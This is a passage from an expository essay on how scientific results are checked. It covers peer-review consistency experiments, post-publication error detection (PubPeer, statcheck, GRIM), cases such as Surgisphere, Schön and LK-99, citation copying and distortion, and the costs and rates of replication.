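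Consistency did not visibly change between the two experiments, although annual submissions increased more than fivefold and many researchers believed that the field's growth had made refereeing more arbitrary. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate what a second committee would have decided. He estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025, while submissions grew about 24-fold and some referees began to write their reports with language models. Huang's method is indirect, and it underestimated the disagreement when he tested it against the 2021 experiment.

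Committees can split on a paper without either one missing an error. Referees had to judge how new and interesting a paper was as well as whether it was correct, and reasonable people differ about what is new and interesting. After Cortes and Lawrence adjusted for some referees being stricter than others, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that only one referee held. The 2021 organizers asked senior committee members about papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the replies, members said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

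In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that made the paper less original. The conference normally accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, but rejected four such papers because of a fatal flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the organizers accepted both papers conditionally.

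The rate at which two committees disagree about papers is a poor guide to how many errors referees miss. It includes differences of taste and leaves out every mistake that both committees overlook. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers by the number of references they contain. Their decisions would match perfectly but have nothing to do with quality. Counting the errors that every referee misses requires an experiment with planted errors, because the experimenters know which errors are there.

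### The case for refereeing

Referees also improve papers, which neither kind of experiment measures. In the best-known study of this, from 1994, Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts as submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine* with the versions ready for publication. Assessors who did not know the study's purpose scored them on 34 items, and 33 improved. The largest gains were in how well authors discussed their study's limitations, judged how far to generalize and chose how strongly to word their conclusions. Editors had also worked on the manuscripts, and the study could not separate their effect from the referees'. The journal had chosen to publish all of these manuscripts, so the result may not apply to those it rejected.

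Clarisse Carneiro and colleagues compared biomedical preprints, which authors post without review, with the versions that journals later published. The journal versions reported about five percentage points more of the information that readers need, such as how the researchers chose their sample size. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a trial that added a referee with a checklist of what a paper should report. This may have improved the papers slightly, but the result was inconclusive. All of these gains are in what authors disclose and how carefully they phrase it, which makes a paper easier to check but doesn't mean that anyone has checked it.

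The other defence is that authors take more care because they expect referees to read their work. This is plausible, but an experiment that starts with a finished manuscript would not detect it, and it is very hard to test in other ways because almost everyone who writes for journals expects to face referees. Cortes and Lawrence studied papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 and concluded that the referees were good at recognizing poor papers but bad at recognizing good ones. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, those with lower scores went on to receive fewer citations, while among the accepted papers, scores and later citations were unrelated. Citations are a rough measure of influence, though, and a poor guide to whether a paper is correct.

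Deterrence is also weaker if a rejected author can try another journal. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues. Many probably deserved to, given how much chance affects the decision. But resubmitting also gives a bad paper several chances to be accepted, and each new set of referees usually doesn't know what the last one found.

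### Readers as checkers

A published paper has far more readers than it had referees, and some of them may notice errors the referees missed. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) tested how likely this is in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*. They asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies already in the tables and figures of a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure. They defined a discrepancy as two statements that cannot both be true. In one table, patients' oxygen consumption went from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres a minute, a fall of 7, but the change was given as a fall of 29.3. The study also reported later examinations of patients it had listed as dead or withdrawn.

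Cole's team knew of 37 discrepancies, and the readers found another two. On average, a reader missed 95.3% of the 39, and 62% of readers found none. Readers typically spent about 20 minutes on the task. Half of them were medical students, but the median number of discrepancies found was also zero among those who weren't. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that runs from one to four.

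Having many readers can make up for some of this. If each reader has a 4.7% chance of noticing a discrepancy, there is a 91% chance that at least one of 50 will notice it, although the chance is much lower for discrepancies that are hard to spot. The other readers benefit only if the one who notices can tell them. In this case, researchers had told the journal about the problems. The journal had the statistics reviewed again but then published only a note that the paper partly duplicated another one. The other paper gave identical numbers but described a randomized trial of 578 patients, whereas the first described an observational study of 391.

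PubPeer, a website that started in 2012, lets anyone comment on any published paper without a journal's permission. Most commenters are anonymous, which lets a graduate student question a professor's figures without risking her career. Authors can reply on the same page, and they sometimes settle the matter by posting the original data. An anonymous comment carries no authority of its own, so good ones usually point to something readers can see for themselves, such as the same photograph in two places.

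Elisabeth Bik, a Dutch microbiologist, has found thousands of duplicated photographs in published papers. Biologists often present their evidence as images, such as photographs of cells under a microscope or of the dark bands that proteins leave on a gel. If one image appears twice with labels from different experiments, at least one label must be wrong. Sometimes an author has picked the wrong file by accident. An accident is less likely if the second copy has been flipped or rotated, or if one patch of cells occurs twice within a single image. Bik screened 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye, and her colleagues Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang confirmed what she found. In 2016 they reported problematic duplications in 782 of the papers, or 3.8%, and thought that at least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation. All of the papers had been through peer review, and the duplications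 were visible in the images.

### Checking the arithmetic

Other checks need only the numbers in a paper. Statcheck, a program by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, finds statistical tests in a psychology paper's text and recalculates their p-values. Authors usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the p-value. For a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom, it has to be about 0.036, so a paper that reports it as less than 0.01 contains a mistake. Nuijten's team ran the program on papers published in eight psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. About half of the papers that reported such tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and about one in eight had an inconsistency large enough to change whether a result counted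 as statistically significant.

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised an even simpler test in 2016, which they called GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". It applies when people give whole-number answers, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. If 20 people answer, their total must be a whole number. A mean of 3.47 would need a total of 69.4, which is impossible. The nearest possible means are 3.45 and 3.50, from totals of 69 and 70. Cole's team used the same reasoning on percentages. One of 200 patients is 0.5% of the group, so 18.1% of them cannot have had a blocked artery.

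An impossible mean doesn't reveal what went wrong. If one of the 20 people had skipped the question, the other 19 could have had a total of 66, which gives a mean of 3.47 to two decimal places. The only mistake would then be failing to mention the missing answer. GRIM also doesn't work for groups of 100 or more, because some whole-number total will match any mean to two decimal places, so it couldn't have detected a wrong mean for 13,488 insurance customers. Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of the 260 psychology papers they examined, and about half of those 71 contained at least one impossible mean.

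Both tests are quick and don't require the authors' cooperation, so a journal could run them on every submission. Some psychology journals now do this with statcheck. Neither test would detect a competent fraud, because someone who invents a data file and then analyses it honestly will report consistent numbers. To catch that, readers need the data or some outside fact that is incompatible with the reported numbers.

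### Thirteen days in 2020

A fact from outside the paper helped expose the best-known failure of refereeing during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 patients from 671 hospitals on six continents. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. In these data, patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were giving for Covid-19, had died more often than those who did not. Three days later the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial.

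Journalists at *The Guardian* pointed out that the paper reported more deaths in its Australian hospitals by 21 April than the whole country had recorded. Surgisphere replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong group. Within a week, more than 100 researchers had signed an open letter asking why the paper named none of the hospitals, why patients on different continents looked so alike, and how a small company could have collected such detailed records so fast. The other three authors commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data. The three retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after it appeared. On the same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study that used the company's data.

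Like the referees, the critics had only the paper and not the data, but there were more of them, they knew about more things and they could compare notes. Spotting the problems took knowledge of how many people had died in Australia and how hospitals keep their records. The critics also had a strong reason to look, because the paper was affecting the treatment of patients during a pandemic. Very few papers attract this kind of attention. The fabricated data in the signature study, for example, went undetected for nine years.

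*The Lancet* changed its rules that September. It now requires more than one author to have seen and verified the data, and for studies of large health databases it looks for at least one referee who knows such data well. Three of the Surgisphere paper's four authors had vouched for records they had never seen. The first rule directly addresses that failure, but referees must still rely on the authors' word.

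### Who pays, and who gets sued

Most people who look for errors after publication do it in their spare time. The three professors who write Data Colada have university salaries, but investigating colleagues is not part of their jobs. Bik left her job in industry in 2019 and lives on consulting, speaking fees and donations. A project called ERROR, at the University of Bern, now pays researchers to examine influential papers and gives them a bonus for finding serious mistakes, much as software companies reward people who report bugs. In 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million to settle a claim that it had used federal grants for research with misrepresented images. Sholto David, the biologist who had reported the images, received about $2.6 million of it under an American law that rewards whistleblowers, far more than almost anyone else has earned by finding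 errors.

Some authors have taken legal action against their critics. In 2014 the cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar sued anonymous PubPeer commenters after a university withdrew a job offer, and a Michigan appeals court decided two years later that they could stay anonymous. Bik criticized a hydroxychloroquine study by the French microbiologist Didier Raoult, and in 2021 his lawyer announced a criminal complaint accusing her of harassment and blackmail. The journal retracted the study in 2024.

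In 2023 Francesca Gino, who wrote the 2012 signature study with four co-authors, sued Harvard and the three Data Colada bloggers for at least $25 million after the blog questioned data in four of her papers. She denies falsifying anything. A federal judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, but by then the bloggers had needed lawyers for a year. Supporters had donated more than $300,000 towards their defence, help that a graduate student could not count on. Fear of such a lawsuit may explain why so many people comment anonymously or keep quiet, although no one can count the errors that readers noticed and never mentioned.

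Journals may do little even when a critic reports a real error. By 2020 they had retracted, corrected or attached a warning to fewer than half of the 782 papers that Bik's team had identified. The rest were unchanged, so an author who found one in a reference list had no reason to suspect a problem.

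## What does a citation show about whether a result was checked?

Someone who relied on the 2012 signature study because researchers had cited it 345 times would be assuming that those researchers had examined it and that at least one of them would have noticed a serious error.

An entry in a reference list looks the same whether or not the citing author checked the result. Suppose a chemist cites a paper that describes a new catalyst. She may have just read the paper and mentioned it as background, which hardly counts as a check, since even people who are looking for errors in a paper miss most of them. She may have checked the result by repeating the reaction to find out whether the catalyst works. Or she may have used the catalyst to make the compound that her own paper is about, which is also a check because she couldn't have made the compound if the catalyst didn't work.

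*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) argues that authors mostly choose references that help them persuade their readers. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, said that citations reflect how useful a source is rather than how good it is.

### Copied misprints

Authors who cite a paper give its volume, page and year, and sometimes get a digit wrong. A later author who makes exactly the same mistake has probably copied the reference from someone else's list. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury used these repeated mistakes to estimate how many citing authors had looked at the original. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless. Of about 4,300 citations to it, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

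So 151 of the 196 authors had apparently copied. If the other 45 had all consulted the original, the share who did so would be 45/196, or 23%. This is generous, because someone copying a reference can mistype it too. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper's list. With probability R the author looks up the original, and otherwise copies what is in the list. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. If N is the number of citations, T the number with misprints and D the number of different misprints, then

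R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

which gives 22%, almost the same answer. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, later pooled twelve famous physics papers and put the share at 18%, with a 95% probability that it was below 34%.

Critics suggested that authors might make the same slip by chance. But if there are about 50 likely misprints, each should appear about four times among the 196, and one appeared 78 times. Some authors had repeated their own mistakes, and adjusting for this raised the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. Simkin and Roychowdhury also looked up 88 of the misprinted references in the citing articles and found that 16 were correct there, so the citation database had introduced those errors.

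A more serious objection is that people can copy a reference to a paper they have read. A physicist might have studied the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper as a student and taken the page number from a colleague's list 20 years later. Simkin and Roychowdhury admitted that they could not rigorously rule this out, but thought it unlikely to be common. Their definition of a "reader" could also overcount readers, since it included anyone who took the details from a reliable database without opening the paper. The misprints are good evidence that most authors got these references second-hand, but they are not enough to support the more famous conclusion that 80% of them had not read the paper.

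It also applies only to very famous papers. Authors are more likely to come across a little-known paper directly. In the model, if ten authors cite a paper, about four of them have consulted it. Even if only a fifth of the authors who cited the signature study had opened it, that would still be 69 people, though they could hardly have spotted the fraud without the data file.

### Misquoted sources

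Other researchers have tested citing authors more directly, by checking whether the sources support the sentences that cite them. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations, meaning any claims that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% were seriously wrong. In a typical minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, authors stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have normal immediate memory, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome.

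The error rate has not detectably improved since the 1980s, and it is only slightly lower in prestigious journals. It varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some studies also counted it as an error to cite a review for a finding instead of the experiment that produced it, which is bad practice but may not mislead anyone about the finding. The papers examined date from 2022 or earlier, so the estimate is of little use for judging references that language models invent.

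About five in six quotations were accurate, which is better than one would expect if most authors didn't know what their sources contained. But an author can copy an accurate sentence from another paper as easily as a page number, and a quotation can be accurate even if the result it describes is false.

### How a hypothesis about muscle became a fact

These error rates treat each citation separately. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, traced the citations for a single claim across a whole literature. The claim was about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database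 that discussed this claim and mapped the 675 citations they made when discussing it.

The map is easiest to picture as three rows of papers. The bottom row has ten papers that report experiments on patients' muscle, of which four support the claim and six weaken or contradict it. The middle row has review articles, which summarize other people's work, and the top row has newer papers of all kinds. Each citation is a line running down to an older paper. Most routes from the top row pass through a few reviews and end at the four supportive experiments. Hardly any lines lead to the other six.

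Authors had mostly ignored the contrary data. Of 214 citations to the ten experimental papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. These all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three other laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the rest, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. The neglect had little to do with rivalry, because two of the six contrary papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive four, and its members rarely mentioned those two again.

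Nobody published a criticism of the contrary data that might have justified citing it less, whereas Greenberg found serious weaknesses in the supportive papers. These papers gave no count of the affected fibres, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it is cut from. He thought many authors didn't know about the contrary papers because no review mentioned them. Authors can also forget results they do know about. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop says that her talks on the genetics of language disorders always cited three twin studies that agreed. For a year or two she left out a fourth that did not, even though she had worked with its authors.

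The second mechanism, which Greenberg called *amplification*, was citing papers that contain no data on the claim. Suppose a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review. There are now 40 citation chains from a later paper to an experiment, but still only four experiments. If 50 more papers each cite one of those ten, they add 200 chains. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations in Greenberg's network grew sevenfold, while supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all the chains. A newcomer who followed several references and found that they agreed would usually have ended up back at the same group.

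Authors also turned a hypothesis into a fact by changing the wording. One early paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper dropped the "may" and cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 27 papers that made some version of this claim about timing. Of the 37 citations they gave for it, nine led to papers that contained nothing about timing. Other authors reversed a finding. A laboratory had found neither beta amyloid nor its parent protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three reviews cited this as confirmation. Ten years later, those three citations were part of 7,848 supportive chains.

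Greenberg found the same habits in grant applications. He obtained nine successful proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, and eight contained biased or invented support for the claim. He did not test whether the claim is true, and studying one claim cannot show how often this happens elsewhere. He also classified the citations himself, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all ten with experimental data. Ten days after his study appeared, The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, wrongly described it as being about the muscles of Alzheimer's patients.

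### Latour's black boxes

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that all scientific facts are made partly in this way. In the 1970s he spent two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, which he and Steve Woolgar described in *Laboratory Life* (1979). He developed the argument in *Science in Action* (1987), writing that a newly published claim is not yet a fact or a mistake, and that which it becomes depends on what later authors do with it.

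At first, scientists citing a result write that a certain team has suggested a hormone may have a certain structure. Then they write that the team has shown it, and later that the hormone has this structure, with the team's paper as a reference. Eventually they drop the reference. At each step the reader learns less about who made the claim, how they reached it and how sure they were. A critic can make the claim seem less certain by putting those details back, for instance by writing that the team "believes" it on the basis of impure samples. Latour called a result that people use without examining how it was established a *black box*, and it becomes harder to question as more work depends on it.

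One of the facts Latour saw become accepted was the structure of TRF, a brain hormone that makes the pituitary gland release another hormone. Two rival teams worked it out in 1969. Other laboratories could then buy synthetic TRF and use it in experiments without thinking about how the teams had found its structure.

Later authors dropped the qualifications from both the beta amyloid claim and the structure of TRF as they repeated them. But if the TRF structure had been wrong, the synthetic hormone would very probably not have worked on the pituitary. The beta amyloid claim had no such test. Some researchers cited the supportive experiments to justify engineering mice that overproduced the protein beta amyloid is cut from. If the mice's muscles deteriorated, that would show that too much of the protein harms muscle, but not that patients have too much of it. The experiment could have succeeded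 even if patients had none.

In Latour's account, a claim becomes a fact by being repeated and by surviving opponents who have laboratories of their own. But the changes in wording that he described look much the same for a well-tested claim and an untested one, so a reader has to find out what later researchers did with the claim.

### When a false result breaks something

In May 2016 Chunyu Han and colleagues at a Chinese university reported that a microbial protein called NgAgo could edit genes in human cells. Many laboratories wanted to use it because it seemed likely to be more flexible than CRISPR, the standard tool, but they couldn't get it to work. By July Gaétan Burgio, a geneticist in Canberra, had posted his failed attempts online, and others were comparing results. The journal published the retraction in August 2017, 15 months after the original paper. Most of these people had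 set out to edit genes, but trying to do so with NgAgo also tested Han's result.

A successful use of a result is stronger evidence for the result when success would be unlikely if the result were false. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of working if the result it relies on is right and a 1% chance if that result is wrong. One success then multiplies the odds that the result is right by 90. If the chances are 60% and 50%, one success multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and ten independent successes multiply them by about six.

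Using a result is therefore a strong test of it in synthetic chemistry, electronics and much of practical molecular biology, where a wrong result usually stops the next step and the user finds out within days or weeks. It is a weaker test where outcomes are noisy. If 20 laboratories build on a false finding in social psychology, and each has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck, on average one will get a positive result. If only that laboratory publishes, the false finding will appear to have led to a new one. Much of nutrition research has the same problem. A doctor who prescribes a useless drug will see many patients recover anyway. Officials who moved the signature box to the top of a form couldn't have told whether it made people more honest without a comparison group that still signed at the bottom.

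Even laboratory tools can fail without anyone noticing. An antibody that attaches to the wrong protein still produces a dark band on a gel. For decades, cancer researchers have worked with cells that came from a different tissue, or even a different species, from the one on the label. The cells grew and gave results, so the experiments seemed to work. In 2017 Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman counted more than 32,000 articles based on such cells. Using a result tests only the part the user depends on, and these researchers depended more on the cells being alive than on their origin.

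Users who run into a failure may not report it. A student who cannot get a published reaction to work may assume she made a mistake, try another method that works, and cite the paper describing that method instead. She and her colleagues then know not to rely on the first paper, but nobody outside the laboratory does. The NgAgo failures became public partly because so many people ran into them at once.

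### Citations after a failed replication

Researchers have compared citations with replication results in psychology and economics, where use is often a weak test. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, took 80 papers from three large replication projects covering leading psychology and economics journals as well as *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had received on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. (*Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, misreported this as "over 150 times more often".) Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that editors and referees may accept weaker evidence for a more interesting claim, but they could not test this explanation.

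The gap may not be general. They acknowledged that it is small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone, and two other teams who studied that project found no difference. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) also concluded that citations do not predict whether a psychology result will replicate. The safest reading is that a high citation count is no evidence that a finding in these fields will hold up, though it is still unsettled whether a high count is a warning sign.

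Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read papers that cited the failed findings after the replications had come out. Only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure. In economics, Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, started with 204 studies that had been retested, 111 of which had failed to replicate. They matched these to unreplicated papers with nearly the same number of citations in each year before the replication, and found no sign that a negative result reduced later citations. But Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found that 228 papers that had failed to replicate received on average 14% fewer citations over 14 years than they otherwise would have.

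These findings conflict less than they seem to. A paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than the papers it is compared with. The decline that Clark's team found also grew with time, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could follow most of their papers for only a few years after the replications. But a 14% decline is small, since an original paper that would have received 100 citations would still receive 86.

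Retraction reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical papers in which retraction reduced yearly citations by 65% and 69%. A retraction notice is attached to the paper, whereas a failed replication is in another paper that the reader may never see. Even so, authors still cite retracted work, sometimes favourably. In January 2021 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 200 papers that had cited the two retracted Surgisphere studies. More than half had used them as evidence without mentioning the retractions, although some may have been close to publication when the retractions came out. A reference copied from an older list carries no warning, and authors who cited a study before its retraction rarely correct their papers.

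A reader can learn more from the sentence around a citation than from the number of citations. If researchers cite a method that they then used successfully, they have probably tested at least part of it. If they cite a finding in their introduction to explain why their topic matters, they may not have tested it. When using a result doesn't test it well, someone has to repeat the study deliberately, but even very famous studies often aren't repeated. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* examined 89 clinical studies with more than 2,000 citations each and found a suitable replication for only 24.

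## How often are results replicated, and why not more often?

Replications make up between one in 100 and one in 1,000 articles in the fields where researchers have counted them. *Replications in Psychology Research* (Makel, Plucker and Hegarty, 2012) searched everything that 100 leading psychology journals had published since 1900. About 1.6% of the articles used the term "replication". In a random sample of 500 of these, only 68% reported an actual replication, which brought the rate down to 1.07%.

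A newer count by Clarke, Lee and colleagues (2024), *The prevalence of direct replication articles in top-ranking psychology journals*, found that only 169 of 84,834 articles from 2010 to 2021, or 0.2%, had a direct or close replication as a main contribution. Makel's team had also counted conceptual replications, so this lower figure doesn't mean that replication had declined. Clarke's team saw hints of a small increase over the period, but 54 of 88 journals had published no direct replications. Journals that said they would consider replications were nearly eight times as likely to publish them, though this may be because editors who like replications both write such policies and accept more of them. In 2015, 12% of 51 social psychology journals welcomed replications in their instructions to authors, and by 2022 only 25% did.

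Some journals accept replications but keep them apart from other articles. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* publishes them only online. By the end of 2020, about five years after the first, it had published 21 replications, according to Replication Index's *Self-Replications in JPSP* (2021). In the half-century before that, it averaged almost 190 articles of all kinds a year.

Rates are lower still in education and economics. Makel and Plucker found that 0.13% of articles in 100 leading education journals were replications, and about half of those shared an author with the original study (reported in Social Science Space, *Replication Is More Common, But Still Too Rare*, 2014). Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues put the rate at 0.1% for the top 50 economics journals from 1974 to 2014 (*The overall incidence of published replication studies in economics is minuscule*,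 2018). Economists often call a reanalysis of the original data a replication too, so tests with new data may be even rarer.

All these figures are shares of articles, not shares of results that someone has tried to replicate. If 10 articles in 1,000 are replications and each tests a different one of the others, about 1% of the results have been retested. If all 10 test the same finding, only about 0.1% have. Counting articles can also understate how many results have been retested, since a single article in 2015 reported replications of 100 psychology studies.

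The counts also miss repetitions that scientists carry out as a step in other experiments. A biologist who wants to know how a drug changes the effect of a gene may first repeat a published experiment without the drug, to make sure her cells behave as described. She will probably report this as a control, without using the word "replication". Makel said that his friends in the natural sciences were baffled by the debate in psychology and education, because replication was a normal part of their work. Natural scientists may well repeat one another's results far more often than a search of their journals suggests. But when a repetition fails, it often doesn't lead to a paper.

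### The experiments that only worked at Bell Labs

In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist of about 30 at Bell Labs in New Jersey, published a paper every week or two. He and his co-authors claimed to have made transistors and superconductors from organic crystals, and a transistor from a single molecule. *Science* named tiny electronic circuits its breakthrough of the year, partly because of this work.

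Times Higher Education's *For whom the Bell tolls?* reported that scientists in Japan and the United States had always failed to reproduce the effects. In Britain, according to the same article, John Singleton at Oxford tried in vain to get one of the devices, a department in Sheffield debated whether to attempt a replication, and Peter Beton in Nottingham tried a different approach to the problem. Few people took the failures as evidence against the results. Physics World reported that the failures seemed instead to confirm the quality of Christian Kloc's crystals, Schön's ingenuity, and the experience of his senior colleague Bertram Batlogg.

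Any one laboratory had some reason to conclude this. If a competent group had a 50% chance of failing when the effect was real, and was certain to fail when it wasn't, one failure would only halve the odds that the effect was real. Ten unrelated failures would cut the odds about a thousandfold. But each group knew mainly about its own failure, so each had only weak evidence, although the combined evidence would have been very strong. Even ten failures would be weaker evidence if they shared a cause, such as not knowing a trick used at Bell Labs. Schön said he had made a crucial insulating layer with a machine at his old university in Konstanz, which gave the other groups one more reason to blame themselves.

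In the spring of 2002, Lydia Sohn at Princeton and Paul McEuen at Cornell noticed that three unrelated papers by Schön contained apparently identical curves, according to DW's *Scandal Rocks Scientific Community*. Even the noise matched, though noise comes from random disturbances and should never be the same in two different experiments. Schön called the duplication a clerical error and offered replacement figures, as Salon (2002) recounted. Bell Labs appointed a committee of outside physicists, who asked for his raw data and found that he had deleted most of it and kept no proper laboratory notebooks. In September 2002 the committee concluded that he had committed misconduct in at least 16 cases and that none of his co-authors had committed any, according to the American Physical Society.

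A failure to repeat Schön's physics experiments would expose his fraud only if people announced the failure and others believed them. He therefore had less to fear than one physicist's reasoning in Physics World would suggest. That physicist had previously thought that scientists faked data in biology rather than in physics, because two nearly identical mice may react differently to the same chemical. A dishonest biologist therefore need not fear that someone will repeat the experiment and quickly prove him wrong, whereas a dishonest physicist should have more to fear.

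The same essay discussed a second physics scandal, which went differently. In 1999 a group at Berkeley announced that it had made two new elements, 116 and 118. Laboratories in Germany and Japan tried to make element 118 and reported that they had failed. The Berkeley group then failed to make it again, re-examined its original data and withdrew the claim in 2001. Only a handful of laboratories could do such experiments, and they were rivals who followed each other's work closely. That probably made it easier to report a failure, since nobody could easily dismiss these laboratories as beginners.

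### LK-99

On 22 July 2023 a small team in Seoul posted two papers online about a grey-black material it called LK-99. The team claimed that, at ordinary pressure and temperatures up to about 127°C, LK-99 was a superconductor, meaning it carried electricity without resistance. Every superconductor that physicists had confirmed at ordinary pressure worked only far below freezing. If the claim was right, LK-99 could transform power lines, magnets and medical scanners.

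It was also cheap to test. The recipe used common compounds of lead, copper and phosphorus, which the chemist ground up and baked in a sealed tube at 925°C. Many laboratories already had the ingredients and a furnace, and the process took a few days. Professional and amateur groups in several countries began at once, and some posted their progress on social media. Within two weeks there were several reports of samples that did not superconduct, along with videos of flakes that half-floated above a magnet, as the Korean team's sample had.

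Other researchers also worked out what the Korean team had seen. Without an explanation, the matter might have stayed open, because the team could have blamed failed replications on poor samples. The team's material showed a sudden drop in resistance at about 104°C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognized this as the temperature at which copper sulfide, a by-product of the recipe, changes its crystal structure. A group in Beijing then measured samples that contained copper sulfide and found a similar drop. A team at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99, and these were insulators. Other groups explained the half-floating flakes by ordinary magnetism. On 16 August, 25 days after the first papers, *Nature* reported that the material was not a superconductor.

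Schön's claims had also been surprising and important, but testing them took rare crystals and a good deal of skill. Outsiders who could not repeat his work doubted themselves because his laboratory was famous, whereas in the other case the laboratory was little known and they mostly doubted the claim.

The pattern is similar in economics. Mueller-Langer and colleagues found that economists were more likely to replicate influential articles and articles by authors at leading institutions. Requiring authors to share their data also seemed to make replication more likely, presumably because it made the work easier. Most results are neither famous nor easy to test, and it is not obvious that anyone should replicate them.

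### What a replication is worth

A team that replicates a result pays for work that benefits everyone who might have relied on that result. In an invented example, a replication costs 6 units, the claim has a 50% chance of being false, and each user who relies on it loses 1 unit if it is false. A replication that settles the question therefore saves each user 0.5 units on average.

A single user who replicated the claim would give up 6 to gain 0.5, and would do better to take the risk. If there are 30 users, they gain 15 in total, so the community comes out 9 ahead. But none of the 30 has a reason to do the replication alone, because that user would still lose 5.5. They could split the 6 evenly, at 0.2 each, but any one of them would do better still by leaving it to the other 29. If the claim has only five users, they gain 2.5 in total, and the replication isn't worth doing even for the community.

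In general, a replication is worth its cost to the community if

n × p × L > C

where n is the number of users, p is the chance that the claim is false, L is what each user loses by relying on a false claim and C is the cost of the replication. In this example, it takes more than 12 users. If the claim had only a 10% chance of being false, it would take more than 60. That is why a low replication rate is not in itself a sign that something is wrong, since a field with thousands of results that hardly anyone uses should leave most of them alone.

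The calculation favors replication because it assumes that all 30 users hear about the outcome in time and act on it. If only 14% of them changed their plans, in line with the drop in citations after failed replications in psychology, the gain would fall from 15 to 2.1, well below the cost. The share could be higher, since people may stop relying on a result before they stop citing it. Still, funding replications may achieve little unless someone also makes sure that users hear about the outcomes.

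A single user of a result will pay to replicate it if enough is at stake. A drug company that would lose 20 units by developing a treatment based on a false claim gains 10 on average by spending 6 on a replication. In 2012 scientists at the drug company Amgen disclosed that they had tried to replicate 53 prominent papers and could confirm only six, as de Bruïne recounts in *How Research Funders Can Support Replication*. Amgen did not say which papers had failed, so other users learned to be more suspicious in general but not which results to avoid.

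### The same sum in dollars

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to quantify this trade-off for biomedical research. IFP's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025) estimates that an average replication costs $75,000, a quarter of the cost of an original paper, and that a paper's findings have about an 11% chance of being unreliable.

A middling paper receives about 50 citations over 15 years. If someone replicates it three years after publication, about 39 of those citations are still to come, and a failed replication might prevent a dozen of them. Few of that dozen would have come from projects that depended on the result. Because there is also an 89% chance that the paper is sound, a replication that costs $75,000 saves, on average, only about $12,000 of misdirected research. IFP gives this as a return of 0.16, where 1 means that the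 money does as much good as it would if spent on new research.

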